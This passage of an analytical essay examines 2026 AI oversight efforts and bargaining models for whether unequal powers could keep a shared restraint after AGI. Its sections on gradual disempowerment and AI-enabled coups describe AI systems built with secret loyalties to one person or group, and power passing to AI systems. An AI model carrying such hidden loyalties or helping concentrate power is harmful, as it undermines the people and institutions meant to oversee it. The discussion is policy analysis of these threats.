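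In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also says it recently worked with METR, an outside evaluator, to stress-test its monitoring systems and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment.

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. Slower training loses a company time in a close race, so they seem to care about more than speed. But they may also have feared lawsuits or angry customers after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and no outside body decided how fast they trained.

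Governments can act without the companies' consent. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its four assessors. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

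The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC can go to court to enforce a subpoena, whereas an evaluator whom a company turns away can only report the refusal. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so it evidently does not assume that it can control the outcome. But the FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which may apply more readily to a misleading safety claim than to a dangerous training run that no customer sees. It is not yet clear whether the lawsuit or the investigation will force the companies to change anything.

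### Declarations without the strongest states

International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" let each signatory decide when testing is needed, which is another form of pragmatic power.

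OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories include two of the leading developers but not the government with the most direct authority over them. China's absence matters because at least one of its developers, DeepSeek, considers itself only months behind the leaders. Although absent from Paris, the United States has a policy on outside evaluation in its separate White House Accord with companies.

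Most countries have no leading AI developer but would still suffer from a serious accident. The Nauru Agreement's members were in a similarly weak position until they jointly limited access to waters that fishing fleets needed. The Paris Call creates no such leverage, because a developer that ignores it loses nothing under its terms.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027.

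The G20 would bring in the United States and China, the two most important states missing from Paris. But it usually works by consensus, so either of them could hold out for weaker wording, as governments have done at nuclear review conferences. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. If the talks stall, binding rules in Britain could therefore be delayed too.

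## Whether unequal actors could keep a shared restraint after AGI

Governments and AI companies spent much of 2026 discussing tests, disclosure and human oversight. Some philosophers want a much larger restraint, the long reflection, in which humanity would work out what it values before making irreversible choices. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), suggest it should begin once humanity is safe from catastrophe.

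Estimates of how long the long reflection would last vary enormously. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill has written of many centuries. *For A Deep Reflection* says that Ord never meant the idea as an exact plan, and predicts that AI will do so much thinking so quickly that the period could be fairly short. The subtitle of a November 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, hints at a limit: "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming."

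### What the powers would give up

The restraint would mainly cover settling other star systems and locking in values. Settlement is included because nobody can recall a probe travelling near the speed of light. Locking in values means making one set of values govern permanently. A government could try this by giving an unchangeable doctrine to the AI systems that run its army and courts.

MacAskill would also consider delaying large-scale mining and energy projects in the solar system. Earth receives only about a billionth of the sun's energy. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he warns that a country or company that seized much of the rest could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority.

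Unclaimed space resembles Hardin's pasture. If anyone may keep what they can grab, each power has a reason to hurry, even if hurrying wastes fuel and material that others could have used. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* calls this "burning the cosmic commons", but says that nobody knows how large the waste would be.

Goldstein and Salib object in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that a long reflection might require society to block ordinary economic growth. At 3 percent a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, which brings radical change while people are still reflecting. They also think that liberal societies have been reflecting on their values for centuries, and ask what new process the proposal would add. The objection about growth is a good argument against freezing the whole economy, but it has less force against a ban on a few irreversible acts, since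 an economy could grow a great deal without sending anything to another star.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could keep up the long reflection for 10,000 years without harming people or the environment. It would also be hard to get anyone to wait. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can big government fend off human extinction* (2020), a hostile review of Ord's book, points out that scientists and entrepreneurs do not follow a philosopher's programme.

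A singleton could make everyone wait, but creating one might itself be irreversible. Alternatively, several powers could keep the restraint together. They might be states, blocs of states or companies, and some would be much stronger than others. MacAskill has since proposed aiming for "viatopia", a society from which many good futures remain within reach. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* includes among its open questions how widely power should be distributed.

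Researchers have studied elite capture in villages, fisheries and governments that all depended on human labour, so applying their findings to powers that have AGI is an inference. Sanctions in Ostrom's successful commons started low and rose for repeat offenders. One difference after AGI is that a power may never need to offend again once it has launched its probes or locked in its values, so the others would have to stop the first breach.

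The numbers in the following illustrations are assumptions, chosen to show how inequality would affect such an agreement. They are not forecasts.

### A bargain among three

Suppose that three actors can share resources worth 100 if they keep the restraint and divide the resources later. Each also has a fallback. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If an extra unit is always worth the same to each actor, everyone gets their fallback plus an equal part of what remains:

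share = own fallback + (100 − all fallbacks added together) ÷ 3.

| Fallbacks | Remainder | Shares under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 10 | 60 | 40, 30, 30 |
| 70, 2, 2 | 26 | 78.7, 10.7, 10.7 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 0 | 100, 0, 0 |

With fallbacks of 20, 10 and 10, the agreement doubles the strongest actor's payoff, so it has good reason to keep negotiating. If the strongest actor's fallback is 70, it gains only about 12 percent by agreeing, while each weak actor gets more than five times its fallback. If the strongest actor's fallback is 100, it has no material reason to agree.

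It might still agree because it cares about fairness or doubts its own judgement about what the future should contain. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are not very hopeful about this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They observe that people rarely act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality, and that many just want more of what they already like, including power.

The weak actors can improve their position if the strongest one's fallback depends on them. Suppose the strongest actor can reach 70 only by trading with at least one of them, and would have 40 if both refused. With fallbacks of 40, 2 and 2, the shares are 58.7, 20.7 and 20.7. By refusing together, the weak actors nearly double what they get. The Pacific island states used the same method when they jointly limited access to their tuna. The method fails if the strongest actor needs nothing the others have.

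### What war would be worth

The strongest actor could also try to take everything by force. Suppose that it has a strength of 6 and faces a coalition with a combined strength of 4. A common formula in the economics of conflict gives its chance of winning as

6^k ÷ (6^k + 4^k),

where k measures how decisive superior strength is. If k is 1, an actor's chance equals its share of the total strength. As k rises, a modest advantage makes victory much more likely.

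Suppose also that war destroys 30 percent of the prize and the winner takes the rest. On average, each side can then expect to gain 70 percent of the prize multiplied by its chance of winning. Neither side should accept less than that in a peaceful agreement.

| k | Strongest actor's chance of winning | Smallest share the strongest would accept | Smallest share the coalition would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
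| 1 | 60 percent | 42 percent | 28 percent |
| 3 | 77 percent | 54 percent | 16 percent |
| 5 | 88 percent | 62 percent | 8 percent |

The two minimum shares always add up to 70 percent. The remaining 30 percent, which a war would destroy, is left to bargain over. Every row therefore has a peaceful division that both sides would prefer to war, but it can be very unequal. At k = 5, the coalition would do better to accept 10 percent than to fight.

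Peace also requires the two sides to roughly agree on who would win a war. At k = 3, if the coalition wrongly put its own chance of winning at 70 percent, it would demand a share of at least 49 percent. The strongest actor would demand at least 54 percent, and no division could satisfy both because the demands total at least 103 percent. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. Companies already withhold much of the evidence about how fast their AI systems are improving, and states preparing for war would presumably hide more.

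The destructiveness of war matters as much as the odds of winning. If an AI-directed cyberattack could disable the coalition and destroy only 5 percent of the prize, the strongest actor would accept nothing below 84 percent at k = 5. If the coalition had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, and war would destroy 90 percent of the prize, the strongest actor would accept as little as 9 percent. Better AI might make such weapons easier to find, which would reduce the protection they now give weak states.

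### Small differences in growth

An agreement that suits everybody when they sign it may not suit them later. Suppose that one actor has 40 percent of the world's economic and military capacity, which grows by 30 percent a year, while everyone else's grows by 20 percent. The actor's share after 20 years is

40 × 1.3^20 ÷ (40 × 1.3^20 + 60 × 1.2^20) ≈ 77 percent.

The faster-growing actor passes 50 percent after about five years. If the original agreement promised it 40 percent of the prize, it would prefer war after a little over six years, assuming k is 3 and war destroys 30 percent of the prize. This would happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the actor would only have grown faster.

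Smaller differences in growth have the same effect over a longer period. If the actor grew 3 percent a year and the others 2 percent, its share would rise from 40 to about 82 percent in 200 years. A long reflection is therefore more exposed to this drift than an ordinary treaty, even if growth is slow.

AGI could make unequal actors more unequal. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that an economy with AGI can turn its output into more AI workers, who then produce more output. Growth would accelerate, and a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much. If it did, a country with more than half of the world's output could eventually leave everyone else far behind without attacking anybody.

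The United States produces about a quarter of world output. The other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it, but AI could also raise the US share sharply. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

Forethought considers technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and the leader's own companies will want to sell abroad. For example, American AI systems might instruct German workers in existing German factories, and the new machines would then be in Germany. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would decline sharply once only AI systems knew the important secrets.

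In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower thousands of times. The leader began with an advantage that lasted between three months and two years. The economic forces in the model pulled the two back together in only 20 to 24 percent of runs. When the advantage lasted three months, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income by year 20 in 39 to 46 percent of runs. When it lasted two years, this happened in 58 to 62 percent.

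These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew many of the model's values evenly from very wide ranges, with little or no evidence to narrow them. The model also has only two economies, so it cannot show whether several followers would combine against a leader. It is still useful for understanding how a lead could last. In the model, this did not require AI that improves itself, because a leader could also learn from wider use of its systems or reinvest its higher income in more hardware.

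### Why the strongest might rule

The farmer at the head of a canal loses a reason to share the water once the canal no longer needs downstream labour. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

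AI could replace the workers and police that governments depend on. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens stopped working, and an automated police force would not refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can often ignore their citizens. This could happen without any ruler planning it. Companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't, so each has a reason to automate even if all of them dislike the result.

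They are mainly concerned with humanity as a whole, and think that much of the power could pass to AI systems rather than to a human elite. If so, the strongest state might not be under anyone's control. Applying their argument to relations between states is a fairly small extension. A country that supplies workers, parts or customers to a stronger one can threaten to withhold them. If AI and robots supplied all of these, the stronger country could ignore the threat.

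*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A restraint that slowed AI development would break this assumption and might keep people necessary for longer. But it would have to begin before the stronger parties stopped needing the weaker ones.

Power could also concentrate suddenly within a state or company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators now rely on other people to fight and govern for them, but an AI workforce could do this work and be loyal only to the head of a state or company. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people use, or restrict the most powerful systems to a small group.

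Such a coup would also threaten a restraint between states. Suppose a government has promised not to lock in its values, and its legislature, courts and army can each stop it from breaking the promise. If a few people seize control with AI systems that obey only them, all three lose that ability at once. The other states would then have to deal with a leader who never agreed to the restraint and no longer needs much domestic support.

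### What could hold the strongest back

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues draw the wrong lesson from oil states. Those states own the oil and need few citizens to extract it. If private citizens owned the AI systems, a government would depend on those citizens to pay taxes and keep the systems running, and they could refuse. Voters who lost their jobs would also demand redistribution, and spending the money would let them keep shaping what the economy produces. Norway has great oil wealth, but its government still answers to voters.

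This reply is persuasive for a democracy that reaches AGI with honest elections and widely owned AI. It is weaker if the government controls the AI systems that enforce its laws, since it could then use them to seize other AI systems from their owners. It also does not apply to foreigners, who cannot vote or strike in the country that dominates them.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave another reason for hope, the "paradox of power". The weaker side in a conflict often improves its relative position because it has less to lose by putting resources into fighting instead of production.

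In a simple example, one actor has resources of 60 and the other has 40. Each decides how much to spend on fighting and uses the rest to produce goods. The two actors then share the goods in proportion to what they spent on fighting, which corresponds to k = 1. If each makes its best choice given what the other does, both spend 25 on fighting. The richer actor produces 35 and the poorer one 15, and each gets half of the total, or 25. The richer actor has lost its advantage, and both are worse off than they would have been in peace.

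Even an actor with 10 units of resources against a rival's 90 would end up with about 32 percent of the goods. But if k is 5, its share falls to about 5 percent, less than the 10 percent of resources it started with. The weak therefore get little protection from Hirshleifer's paradox when a modest advantage nearly guarantees victory. AI might create such conditions, and so a high k, if a slightly better system could find and disable a rival's weapons before the rival responded.

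Technology that favours defence would help. If the coalition's strength of 4 counted double when it defended its own territory, the strongest actor's chance of winning at k = 3 would fall from 77 to 30 percent. In space, though, strong defences might protect whoever arrived first, including a power that had broken the restraint. One participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that even a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by building solar collectors in space first. A restraint on space resources would therefore have to bind weak powers as well as strong ones.

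Even a dominant power might gain from trading with others. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority that wants a pleasant, fairly conventional society and a minority that wants to create as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups may also differ in patience or tolerance for risk, which allows further trades.

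The gains from trade shrink if both sides always want more of the same resources and have very different uses for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a group that doesn't care about suffering could extract concessions from one that does by threatening to cause it. A ruthless actor might therefore do better than its strength would suggest. They add that any bargain depends heavily on how power is distributed and on what happens if there is no agreement, so trade cannot protect weak actors who have lost their alternatives to a deal.

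Strong powers can form coalitions as well as weak ones. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated for decades to keep others from getting nuclear weapons. Forethought describes a version of this problem with 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and eventually outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition, since the next one might exclude them. But they might join anyway if they shared an ideology or could use AI to make binding promises to one another.

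Together, these replies make rule by the strongest actor less likely when its advantage is moderate, war would bring it heavy losses, and it still needs something from the others. None of them works well once one actor is so far ahead that it can win a war with few losses and produce everything it needs.

### Would a single authority be safer?

A singleton would avoid some of these dangers. It could stop wars, hold back a region that grew too fast, and enforce a ban on launches without having to persuade several governments. But anyone who captured it would control everything, with no outside power left to resist.

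A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a self-interested group has a 1 percent chance each year of permanently capturing any given authority. Over 200 years, the chance that it captures a singleton is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent.

If three separate powers independently face the same risk of capture, the chance that all three are captured is about 65 percent, but at least one almost certainly would be. Having three powers is therefore safer only if the others can contain a captured one. If a single captured power could launch its probes or conquer the rest, having three would create three places where the restraint could fail.

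Assuming that the three powers are independent is also optimistic. If they all ran their armies on AI from the same company, a secret loyalty in that company's systems could give one person or group control of all three at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* disputes the idea that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. Some readers of an early draft thought the dictator could reflect with the help of AI and come to want what is truly good. The paper responds that people who start with different values may reach different conclusions after reflecting, and may not act on a conclusion they dislike. A very small group in power is also less likely to include anyone with the right values, so there may be nobody to make the trades that might otherwise lead to an excellent future.

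Goldstein and Salib give an example in which a small group with good morals tries to seize power. The attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, and success leads to half of the best achievable value, so the expected value is 10 percent of the best. A liberal society that was certain to reach 45 percent would be much better. They chose the numbers to illustrate expected value, and a liberal society is not certain to reach any particular level. But the example may also overstate the value of seizing power, because it counts failure as worth nothing, and a failed or corrupted dictatorship could be far worse than nothing.

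They also emphasise that democracies can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. This ability matters more if rulers might live for centuries, or if AI systems could carry out a dead ruler's orders forever. A singleton could in principle hold elections and divide its powers, but if it were captured, those safeguards would have to work without help from any foreign government.

### Safeguards

**Limits on growth** would address drift directly. In the earlier illustration, holding the fast-growing actor to 22 percent a year rather than 30 would leave it with about 48 percent of capacity after 20 years instead of 77. Its share would still grow by 8 percentage points, so the limit would have to be strict.

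Such a limit would be hard to verify, because an actor could hide improvements in software much more easily than new factories. The leader would also lose a lot, and slower growth would mean later cures and lower incomes for everyone who would have shared in them. Limiting every power's growth equally would freeze the existing ranking, which is how China sees proposals to freeze nuclear arsenals. Limiting only the leader would let the others catch up, but the leader would have to agree. It may be easier to let the leader grow and oblige it to transfer part of its extra income, though this also depends on the leader's continued willingness to pay.

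Shared control of computing power might restore some of the dependence that AI removes. Large AI systems run on specialised chips in big data centres, which inspectors can find and count. The powers could spread these centres over several territories and require several governments to approve the largest uses, which would let a weaker power withhold its approval.

The starting point is very unequal. Forethought put American AI computing power at about nine times China's in October 2026. The host of a data centre could also seize it, so no single host should have enough capacity to overpower the others. Sytsma cites research suggesting that better algorithms account for roughly 40 to 60 percent of improvement in frontier AI. As algorithms improve, a secret data centre below the agreed size could become dangerous, so the powers would have to keep lowering the limit.

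Davidson and colleagues recommend related measures against coups. They want AI developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and to give several groups access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one independent supplier. These measures make it harder for one group to take over a state, but they can conflict with the restraint, because more groups with access to very powerful AI might be able to launch a probe or build a weapon. Sharing a system under joint supervision carries less of this risk than handing out copies.

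**Guaranteed shares** would promise each power, or each person, some part of the resources humanity eventually uses. These shares could be small. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a small fraction of all resources could nearly satisfy many moral views, because those views do not always demand more.

A guarantee must still give the strongest actor at least its fallback. If the total is 100 and the fallbacks are 70, 2 and 2, the two weak actors cannot both receive more than 15. Actors with initial fallbacks of 20, 10 and 10 might agree to split the total 40, 30 and 30, but the strongest would want to abandon the agreement if its fallback later rose to 70. The weak would be safer if they already held their share as land, computing power or defended territory rather than as a promise of future payment.

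MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent systems could enforce unbreakable contracts, which would remove much of the need for trust. Goldstein and Salib doubt that parties who already have contracts, laws and elections would want anything so strong. A contract that nobody can change is also a form of lock-in, which the long reflection is supposed to prevent. The parties could limit this danger by making only a few rules permanent, such as the minimum shares and the ban on conquest, and giving the rest an expiry date. Weak parties might regret the expiry dates if their position had worsened when the rules lapsed.

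All of these safeguards would be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose each of three actors has an equal chance of having a fallback of 70, while the other two have fallbacks of 2. On average, each can expect a third of the total, but two of them will receive only 10.7 each. A guarantee of a third each has the same average without the risk, so cautious actors should prefer it. An actor already confident of winning doesn't have this reason to agree. Sytsma likewise found that a follower achieves much more by acting while the gap is small, and that little can stop a leader whose AI is rapidly improving itself.

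The guarantees would also have to specify who receives the shares. If they went to governments, a ruling group could keep most of a country's share, and its citizens might gain nothing from an agreement that looked fair between states. Payments to individuals would be harder to divert, but a government that no longer needed its people's labour could still tax the money away. Other powers could make a country's share conditional on its people receiving it, much as donors attached conditions to village grants in Sierra Leone. Such a condition would work against a weak government, but nobody could easily withhold a share from the strongest.
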